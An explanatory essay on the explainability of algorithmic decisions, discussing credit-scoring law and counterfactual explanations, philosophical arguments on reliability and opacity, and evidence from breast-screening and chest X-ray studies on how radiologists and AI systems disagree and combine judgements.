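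The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Developers will have to test and document these systems, and design them so that a person can oversee them and disregard their output. An amendment has moved these duties to 2 December 2027. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Act also gives borrowers a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a lender could not avoid it by showing that an officer had really considered the case.

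Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, American lenders have long had to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, and "your score was too low" does not count. Some lenders use both a formula and a person. Under the regulation's official commentary, if the applicant failed at the formula, these lenders must draw the reasons from the factors it scored. If she passed and an officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The American rule therefore depends on the stage at which the application failed, unlike the SCHUFA ruling, which depends on how strongly the lender relied on the score.

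### Secrecy, complexity and missing reasons

These laws deal with several obstacles to understanding at once. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of technical knowledge, and by the way machine-learning models work.

SCHUFA kept its factors and weights secret, so OQ could not have seen the formula even if it was simple enough to print on one page. The maker of COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, has also kept its formula secret. This kind of opacity never affected the people who built the system, and disclosure removes it completely.

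A credit-scoring system can still be hard to understand after the lender discloses it. A borrower may be unable to read a regression equation, and nobody could work by hand through the 20,000 variables in the Chinese business lender's system. But an expert with access can run the system on altered files to find out which facts changed the result, then explain the findings in plain words. The CJEU evidently had this sort of help in mind when it refused to accept complexity as an excuse.

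Sometimes an expert can work out what a network does and still find no reason that a person can grasp. For example, a network might raise the estimated risk for people whose newest account is between 14 and 17 months old, but only if they hold exactly two credit cards. The expert could confirm that the network does this without being able to say what it has to do with repaying a loan. The pattern may be a real regularity that nobody has understood, or an accident of the data.

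Simple formulas can have the same defect. Under the American commentary, lenders must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she cannot see how it bears on her creditworthiness. A rule that deducts 20 points for an old car is easy to follow, but it shows her only what counted against her, not why it should count.

### A counterfactual explanation with numbers

The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The lender looks for the smallest change to the applicant's file that would have led to approval, and tells her what it is. The lender can do this without understanding how the model works, by running altered files through it.

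Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points. It deducts one point for each percent of her credit limit in use and 30 for each payment missed in the past two years, then adds 10 for each year since she opened her oldest account. The pass mark is 420. An applicant who uses 80% of her limit, has missed two payments and opened her first account three years ago gets 500 − 80 − 60 + 30 = 390, so the lender refuses her. She would have gained the missing 30 points if she had used 50% of her limit, missed one payment fewer or opened her first account three years earlier.

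| | Her file | Enough for approval | Size of change | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit in use | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Oldest account | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years | 4 years | 0.75 |

To say which change is smallest, the lender has to compare percentages, payments and years. Wachter and her co-authors suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people:

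d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is her actual file, x′ is the altered one, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of fact k, meaning the median distance from the middle value. With the invented figures in the table, the nearest approved file is the one with a six-year-old account. This is the least useful of the three answers, because all she can do is wait. It is also misleading as a forecast, because a search that alters one fact at a time does not account for changes in the others. If she misses no more payments, the two she has already missed will drop out of the two-year window within two years, and her score will then be at least 470.

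American lenders can arrive at yet another answer by comparing her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, which is one of the methods the official commentary accepts. Suppose those applicants, on average, have also missed two payments and have three-year-old accounts, but use 50% of their limits. She falls short only on credit use, so the notice names only that. If one of her missed payments was the bank's mistake, correcting it would have got her the loan, but nothing in the notice would lead her to check her payment record.

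Even a complete list of counterfactuals would not explain to a refused borrower why a missed payment takes 30 points off her score. The lender's only answer may be that people who missed payments defaulted more often in its old records, which is a fact about other borrowers. The list also would not explain why the pass mark is 420, which depends on what the lender earns from a good loan and loses on a bad one.

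A counterfactual explanation describes what would raise a refused borrower's score, which may not lower her risk of default. If she pays off her credit card with money borrowed from her brother, her score will rise to the pass mark, although she owes as much as before. The explanation also covers only facts that the formula uses. Three years of rent receipts might be the best evidence she has, but the explanation will never include them if the formula doesn't use rent payments.

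A refused borrower can still use the reasons she is given. She knows which entries to check and can point out any that are wrong. But she has no way to argue that a correct entry means something different in her case than it usually does.

### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think demands for explanation are often misplaced. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has never worked the way people who make these demands assume. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and were right to, because it helped. Plausible theories about causes have also led them to give useless or harmful treatments. London concludes that carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it reaches its results.

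Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) give this view a theory of knowledge in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*. Their theory builds on process reliabilism, the position that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people don't know how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light because eyesight is reliable. Computational reliabilism extends the idea to computer systems. A user is justified in believing an output if there are good signs that the system is reliable. These signs include tests of whether the program works as designed and matches the world, checks that small disturbances do not upset its results, a record of its successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts who built it.

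Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would add as much as people expect. If a second program explains the output of the first, the user needs a reason to trust the second. They accept that a doctor with a reliable output still faces ethical questions about what to do with it.

Amber Ross (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI and the Expert*. Laypeople accept the verdicts of specialists whose reasoning they could not follow even if they heard it. A patient who believes a pathologist's report is acting reasonably. Ross suggests that people may be in much the same position with some opaque systems, and that the conditions for rightly trusting an expert can serve as a model for using them.

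These arguments suit the lender. It has thousands of accounts on which to test a formula, it loses money when the formula fails, and it doesn't need to know why old cars are linked to defaults. In the car loan experiment, the lender still earned more with the equation than with the underwriters, even though the underwriters could have given reasons for their decisions.

But "reliable" means reliable on some class of cases, and the lender has to choose the class. Suppose a formula is correct for 92% of applicants with long credit histories and 72% of those with short ones. If 900 of 1,000 applicants have long histories, it is correct for 828 + 72 = 900 people, or 90%. A lender that relies on the 90% figure for an applicant with a short history is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the class the generality problem, and they raised it against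 reliabilism long before anyone applied the theory to computers.

A lender never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. In London's example, doctors could give aspirin to some patients, withhold it from others, and observe both groups. Unless a lender runs a similar trial by lending to some people it would normally refuse, its claim to be reliable is weakest for refused applicants, who have the most reason to question it.

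An explanation can also reveal a fault that tests of accuracy miss, so even a lender that cares only about being right has some use for reasons. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a readable set of rules, gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, but a doctor who used it to send asthmatic patients home could have killed them. In lending, a formula might learn that people with past arrears repay reliably, when in fact they repaid because the lender's staff telephoned them every week. If the lender then stops the calls because the scores look good, it will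 not expect the defaults that follow.

Suppose 80% of a lender's refusals are correct, in the sense that the applicant would have defaulted. This may justify the lender's belief that a particular applicant would default, but it gives her nothing to respond to. She cannot dispute the 80%, and she cannot show that she is one of the other 20% without knowing which facts led to her refusal.

Ross's comparison with experts only partly supports her argument. A patient who doubts a pathologist can ask for a second opinion, and another pathologist will examine the tissue again. A refused borrower can try another bank, but if that bank buys its scores from the same agency, the borrower doesn't get an independent second opinion. Experts can also question each other in terms they both understand, even when the patient can't follow. When a network has no reasons that people can grasp, other experts can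 test its results but have no argument to examine.

### Whether people are any less opaque

Lenders can reply that loan officers' minds can't be inspected either, so it seems unfair to demand more of a formula. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) defend this position in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that people often don't know why they made a decision, and conclude that critics hold algorithms to a standard that no human meets.

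*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a well-known experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. Virtually all of them denied that position might have influenced them when the researchers suggested it. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of his debts may similarly be wrong about her reasons.

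Zerilli and colleagues still see value in explanations. People who ask a loan officer for reasons want to know what she was aiming at and what she believed to be true, not how her brain worked. An algorithm should likewise have to give the considerations that led to its result, rather than describe its internal machinery. The CJEU took a similar position when it held that handing over a formula explains nothing to most people.

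In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that algorithms should sometimes be held to a higher standard than humans. In one of their examples, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because the system took the person for something else. People need to know not only that the system made this mistake but also what in its design led to it, although they would not ask for the equivalent from a human driver.

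The same reasoning applies to some extent in lending. When a loan officer says "you owe too much", a borrower can guess roughly how the officer would treat a slightly different case, because they share a sense of which differences matter. Such guesses can be badly wrong when a network reacts to the exact number of credit cards a borrower has. A bank may also use one formula to decide every application, so a single flaw can harm thousands of people. Both lenders and regulators therefore have a reason to examine how the network works. A description of its design would help an individual borrower less, because she could not use it to dispute her own refusal.

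In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), Uwe Peters accepts that people's reports of their reasons are often inaccurate when they give them. But he argues that people who state a reason then tend to act in ways that fit it, partly because others will hold them to it. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because he uses more than half of his credit limit. If he comes back using 40%, she will find it awkward to refuse him again, or to approve a friend who uses 80%. Her explanation may have been wrong about why she refused him, but it has become a fairly good guide to what she will do next. A program that generates explanations for a credit model has no such effect on the model.

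If Peters is right, the stocking experiment is weaker evidence against trusting the reasons people give than it looks. The shoppers made one choice and had no later decisions to keep consistent with the reasons they gave. Loan officers see similar cases every day, and their colleagues can remind them of what they said before.

Peters's argument shows that giving reasons can make a loan officer more predictable, but not that it makes her more accurate. If she was put off by an applicant's accent and cited his credit use to hide this, he has still lost his loan, and she now has to apply an invented rule to others. The lender may also lose, because an officer who feels bound by the reason she gave one applicant may ignore a good reason to treat the next one differently.

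Predictability still matters a lot to the refused borrower. The applicant with 390 points who hears that 50% credit use would have been enough may spend a year paying down her card, then find that the lender has refitted its formula or raised the pass mark. The explanation was true when she received it, and no one had promised her anything. The lender could choose to promise to honour the stated terms for, say, a year if nothing else in her file gets worse. It would then have to lend to some people who had met the terms with a relative's money.

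## Mammograms on which the radiologist and the AI disagree

Breast screening programmes can settle more disagreements between humans and AI than lenders can, because lenders rarely find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. If a radiologist sees nothing on a mammogram but the AI gives it a high score, the clinic can call the woman back and take a biopsy to check for cancer. Several European programmes have recorded what happened after such disagreements.

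### Double reading and the consensus conference

Radiologists also disagree with each other, and screening programmes have a procedure for it. In Germany, two radiologists independently read four images of each woman, two of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or magnified images, and some women then have a biopsy.

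At the 12 German sites that Eisemann and colleagues studied, about 118 in every 1,000 women had their scans discussed at a conference. Of these, 42 were recalled, and about 10 of those recalled had a biopsy. Nearly two-thirds of the women whose scans were discussed therefore had no further test of whether the suspicion was correct.

Screening programmes can use AI at different points in this procedure. The German sites used it to prompt radiologists to look again. A Stockholm hospital used it as a third reader, and the scans it flagged also went to the conference. Two trials, one in Sweden and one in Spain, used it to decide how many radiologists would read each scan.

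### Alerts and "normal" tags in Germany

The German PRAIM study included 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software. The software tagged the lowest-scoring scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the highest-scoring scans, it showed nothing until the radiologist had reached a verdict. If she called such a scan unsuspicious, an alert marked the region the software had flagged as suspicious, and she could accept or reject the alert.

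The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged "normal" to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

| | AI alert on a scan the radiologist had cleared | Radiologist's suspicion despite a "normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 2,233 | 8,032 |
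| Recalls | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |

Recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer much more often than the AI group's average of 14 or 15 cancers per 100 recalls, and recalls that went against a "normal" tag found it much less often. The clinics recalled 95 women with "normal" tags for each cancer found. Those recalls were worthwhile on average only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, which some doctors and patients may well believe.

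The figure of 38 in 100 covers only the alerts that a radiologist found convincing on a second look and that the conference then upheld, so it does not measure the AI on its own. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is certain only for cancers that the other radiologist also missed, because a single suspicious reading would have sent the scan to the conference without the alert.

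The effect of the "normal" tag is harder to judge. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may discourage radiologists from recalling healthy women, but the unadjusted counts do not show this. The software also scored the scans of women whose radiologists did not use it, and nobody saw the tag on those scans. Among women with low-scoring scans, clinics recalled 1.1% when no radiologist used the software and 1.2% when at least one did.

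They also found more cancers among low-scoring scans when the tag was hidden than when it was shown (23 per 100,000 compared with 13). The tag may have led some radiologists to look less carefully, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 on scans with no mark. But there were only 45 such cancers, and the two groups had different mixes of radiologists, so the tag may not have caused the difference.

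### Alerts that radiologists rejected

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the study cannot show how often they were right. A woman whose radiologist rejects an alert normally doesn't have a biopsy, so this is another case of selective labels. If she has cancer, it may be found only when she notices a lump or attends her next screening, and the study required just 200 days of follow-up. The same is true of the 536 alerts that a radiologist accepted but that did not lead to a recall. Further tests therefore followed only 541 of the 2,233 alerts, or 24%.

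The AI was right in at least 204 of these conflicts, or 9%. If cancer was as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones (19%), radiologists sent home about 220 more women with the disease. If the radiologists were good at recognising false alarms, that number could be close to zero. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

It can take years to show that an AI alert was false. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study by researchers in Norway, examined scans with high AI scores that both radiologists had called negative. The researchers treated a woman as free of cancer only if her next two screening rounds were also negative, which could require up to six years of follow-up.

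Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one an interval cancer. It may have been visible on the original scan or may have grown since. Kelly and colleagues found that the Google system would have flagged 25% of the interval cancers in their British data, so some of the AI's flags that look like false alarms at first are early warnings of cancer.

Suspicions that radiologists dismiss can also turn out to be justified. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, from a Swiss programme that usually sends about 10% of scans to a consensus conference. Among women who later had an interval cancer, 26% had been sent to the conference at their previous screening, and about half of those women had undergone further tests that found nothing. When radiologists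 looked at the old scans again, they judged that 31% of the cancers had potentially been missed. They saw no abnormality in the other 69% even in hindsight, so the original radiologists had reasonable grounds for clearing those women.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

The German radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual program for the rest, because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images at once and because conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. This switching put more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group, which made the AI group's cancer detection look worse than it was.

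Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit while collecting data and changed their analysis. They weighted the women's data so that the two groups matched on the AI's predictions and on which radiologists had read the scans. Before weighting, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After weighting, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, which is 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was about the same in both groups.

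More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from the correction. The researchers tested the correction in several ways, including a placebo analysis with no real use of AI, which showed almost no effect, as it should have. One of the researchers, Stefan Bunk, works for the company that sells the software. Radiologists who preferred to read suspicious scans without the AI saw few alerts, and they might have accepted fewer than 48% if they had seen more.

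### The AI as a third reader in Stockholm

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently. A flag from any of the three sent the scan to a consensus discussion. In 2025 Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, reported what the panel did with each combination of flags:

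| Flagged by | Scans discussed | Recalled | Cancers | Share recalled | Cancers as share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 82.6% | 34% |

(The recalls add up to 1,353, five more than the total the researchers give.)

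The panel recalled women three times as often when one radiologist had flagged the scan as when only the AI had. Yet the women recalled because of the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 13% of the women recalled because of the AI had invasive cancer, compared with 3% of those recalled because of one radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panel relied more on a radiologist's flag than on the AI's, and that this may reduce the benefit screening programmes get from AI.

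Another of their explanations, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, is that the AI may flag scans whose signs of cancer are less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that sees nothing on such a scan has some reason to dismiss the flag, even if it has no prejudice against software.

An unbiased panel could have produced the same percentages. Suppose it recalls every woman whose chance of cancer it puts at 3% or more, whoever flagged the scan. Suppose also that 86 of the AI's 1,886 flags show a clear lesion with a 22% chance of cancer, and the other 1,800 show faint specks with a 0.5% chance. Of the single radiologist's 1,858 flags, 263 show something with a 3.4% chance, and the rest fall below the threshold. The panel would then recall 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by the radiologist, and would find cancer in 22% and 3.4%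 of the women it recalled.

The scans that the panel dismissed would be better evidence. If 5% of the women behind the 1,800 dismissed AI flags had cancer at the time, the panel sent home a group at higher risk than the 263 women it recalled on one radiologist's suspicion, and so undervalued the AI. A rate of 0.5% would give no reason to think so. Dembrower and colleagues planned to look at interval cancers once enough time had passed.

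The trial gives firmer evidence about scans that the AI did not flag. The panel recalled 623 women whose scans only radiologists had found suspicious, and 18 of them had cancer. These women made up almost half of all recalls but had only 8% of the cancers. The absence of an AI flag was therefore good evidence that a woman was healthy, even when both radiologists had found her scan suspicious. If the panel had always followed the AI in these cases, it would have spared 605 healthy women further tests but missed 18 cancers.

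The Stockholm system flagged 5.5% of all scans, while the German alert was set to respond to the top 1.5%. A lower threshold adds less suspicious scans, and a sensible panel dismisses more of them. So the German radiologists did not necessarily trust the AI more, even though 24% of their alerts led to a recall, compared with 4.6% of the scans that only the AI flagged in Stockholm.

### Trials of the whole procedure

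Counts of flags and recalls leave out the cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed. Researchers can include them by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI, then counting the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) in each group. The MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women in Sweden. Its final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues.

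In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among the 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

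MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by no more than a limit set in advance. The limit was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, or about 2.1 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. The confidence interval extended to an 18% higher rate, so the AI group passed narrowly. The choice of 20% is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable in return for less work, as AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

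The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the result does not establish that AI prevents them. With counts of this size, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 13 cases (the square root of 82 + 93), and the observed difference was 11. Even so, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. Passing the test also does not show that the AI was right when it disagreed with a radiologist, because a procedure can pass if the AI corrects some errors and causes about as many others.

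There is stronger evidence that screening was more sensitive in the AI group. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in that group (80.5%) and 262 of the 355 in the other (73.8%), counting interval cancers in both totals. Most of this improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

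### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, whose results appeared in March 2026, went further by testing a procedure in which the AI alone cleared low-risk scans. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba went through two procedures in parallel. In the standard one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI classified 19,917 scans as normal, and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with its help.

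The AI procedure found 228 cancers and the standard procedure found 198. Both found 174 of these, the AI procedure alone found 54, and the standard procedure alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were in scans that the AI had cleared without a human reader. Radiologists in the standard procedure read the same scans, so the researchers learned of cancers that a clinic using only the AI procedure would have missed.

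*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, because radiologists helped by the AI missed another 13 cancers that the standard procedure caught. The company adds that its software is not approved to clear scans on its own.

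The AI procedure improved detection but also recalled more women, 5.5% compared with 4.8%. The increase exceeded the trial's limit of 5% in relative terms, so the procedure failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. It recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as ordinary ones.

Eisemann and colleagues had simulated a similar procedure with the German data and expected recalls to fall by 15%. Their calculation removed the recalls of women with "normal" tags and left everything else unchanged. But radiologists may behave differently when they read only scans that the AI has not cleared, and the Spanish radiologists also had AI support while reading. Researchers still cannot count all the errors in the Spanish trial. A cancer that both procedures missed does not help to compare them, and doctors treated the women whose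 cancer only one procedure had found, so nobody could see whether it would have become an interval cancer.

### When a biopsy does not settle the matter

A biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious area contains cancer, but not always whether finding the cancer helped the woman. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond a milk duct. Some but not all of these lesions become invasive cancers.

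More than half of the additional cancers in the German AI group were DCIS. After adjustment, the rate of DCIS was 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. The rates of invasive cancer were 5.2 and 4.8 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, the AI group had more of the least aggressive grade and fewer of the most aggressive. However, of the 204 cancers found after an alert, 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS, so overdiagnosis of DCIS cannot explain most of the AI's successes in those conflicts.

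Estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about whether to count DCIS. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports on a study of ordinary screening that estimated overdiagnosis at 3.7% of the cancers screening finds. That figure may not apply to the additional cancers that AI finds, because they are a different mix of cancers.

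The Swedish trial offers a way to investigate this. Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group over the same period, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same amount of disease. If AI found those cancers early, the other group should catch up in later screening rounds, provided both groups are screened the same way from then on. Any gap that remains after many years would suggest overdiagnosis. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, most of the additional cancers found at screening were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, so early detection is a plausible explanation for many of them.

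Even complete follow-up would show only how many women were overdiagnosed, not which ones, because once a surgeon has removed a ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), nobody can observe whether it would have spread. Suppose a radiologist rejects an AI alert over a lesion that would never have spread. A biopsy would have confirmed the AI's finding, but the woman has avoided an unnecessary operation. The radiologist could not have known that the lesion would never spread, and if she rejects an alert over a similar lesion in another woman, it may become invasive before the next screening.

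## How radiologists revise an estimate after seeing the AI's

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists how probable an abnormality was, with and without the AI's prediction. Their answers show how far the prediction changed their estimates, whereas screening records show only whether a radiologist accepted an AI alert.

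The study's participants were 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The cases came from 324 past patients with chest X-rays. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 trained on 224,316 X-rays. It uses only the image and returns a probability for each of several abnormalities. Before starting, the radiologists saw results from earlier tests of the AI and 50 examples of its output.

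The researchers varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether she saw the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Most participants assessed 60 patients, 15 under each of the four combinations, and saw each patient only once. Their assessments can be used to compare averages, but not to see how one radiologist's view of one patient changes. Another 33 radiologists therefore assessed the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

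Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test comparable to a biopsy, so the researchers had five experienced chest specialists read every X-ray alongside the patient's history. An abnormality counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because every patient was assessed whatever the original radiologist had decided. But accuracy here means agreement with the panel, which can be wrong. The panel also saw the same histories as some of the participants, so a misleading note could have led both to the same mistake and made the history look more useful than it was.

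### More information without more accuracy

The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained some information that the AI's predictions lacked.

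Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the patient's history did make them more accurate, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

The AI improved the radiologists' estimates when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and made them worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure gave better estimates with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was there gave worse ones. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits from the AI, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefit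 more.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on using the panel's verdict as the standard. When the researchers instead used the average judgement of the other participants, the AI outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists. Under either standard, radiologists did not benefit on average from seeing the AI's predictions.

More evidence should not make a careful person less accurate on average, because she can ignore evidence that is worthless. Middling AI predictions did make radiologists less accurate, which suggests that they were combining the AI's evidence with their own in the wrong way.

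### The correct revision

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. The odds that a patient has it are the probability that she does divided by the probability that she does not, or 1 to 9 here. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common that evidence is among patients with the condition divided by how common it is among those without it.

A radiologist finds an X-ray suspicious. If such X-rays are three times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it, the odds that the patient has it rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. The AI then flags the same X-ray, and its flags are six times as common among patients with the condition. If the flag is independent of her reading, the odds rise to 18:9, a probability of 67%.

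Independence here means that, among patients with the condition, the AI flags the X-rays she found suspicious no more often than the others, and that the same holds among patients without it. This is implausible when both look at the same image, since an old scar may look like disease to both. What she needs to know is how much more common a flag is among patients with the condition *when she has already found the X-ray suspicious*. The full rule is

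final odds = prior odds × factor for her reading × factor for the AI, given her reading

If the last factor is 2 instead of 6, the odds are 6 to 9, or 40%.

The same overall accuracy is compatible with either answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition. The radiologist finds 60 of those 100 suspicious, and 180 of the other 900. The AI flags 60 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. These numbers give the factors of 3 and 6, but they leave open how often the two pick out the same patients:

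| Patients picked out by both | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the signals are independent | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| If they overlap | 48 | 72 | 40% |

In the second row, most of the AI's false alarms are X-rays that had also misled the radiologist. The AI's flag alone would justify the same 40% estimate (odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 6, are 6 to 9). Her agreement adds no further evidence in this example, although her reading is useful when she has no AI.

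### Two departures from the rule

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist revises her estimate with an equation in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(factor for the AI) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

For a radiologist who follows the rule, b and d both equal 1. When b is smaller than d, the radiologist shows automation neglect, giving the AI less weight than its record warrants. In the version of the equation that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. A weight of 0.26 reduces a factor of 6 to 6^0.26, or about 1.6.

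The other error concerns which factor she uses for the AI. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading uses 6 where she should use 2. The two errors can occur separately or together. If she gives full weight to her own 25%, the possible results in the overlapping example are:

| | Full weight on the AI | Weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap (factor of 2) | 40% | 29% |
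| Ignores the overlap (factor of 6) | 67% | 35% |

A radiologist who makes both errors estimates 35%, which is closer to the correct 40% than if she made only one of them. Training her to trust the AI more, without teaching her about the overlap, would move her estimate towards 67%.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain why the AI made some estimates worse. A radiologist who only underweights the AI revises her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Any resulting change in her decision is to the correct one, so she is never worse off for having the AI's help.

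Ignoring the overlap can make her revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 patients, the AI gives a middling score to 20% of those with the condition and 10% of those without it. On its own, a middling score doubles the odds of the condition. But among the patients whose X-rays she found suspicious, the AI gives that score to 20% of those with the condition (it flags the rest) and 40% of those without. For these patients a middling score halves the odds, so it should lower her estimate from 25% to 14%. If she ignores the overlap, she raises it to 40%.

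Agarwal and colleagues estimated that for 22.5% of the radiologists' unaided readings, ignoring the overlap would push the radiologist's estimate the wrong way. In those cases the AI moved radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. For another 52.4%, ignoring the overlap would push it the right way but too far, and the AI moved radiologists about 3 points further away. In the remaining 25.1%, the AI brought them 9.5 points closer. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel out, which fits the lack of an average benefit.

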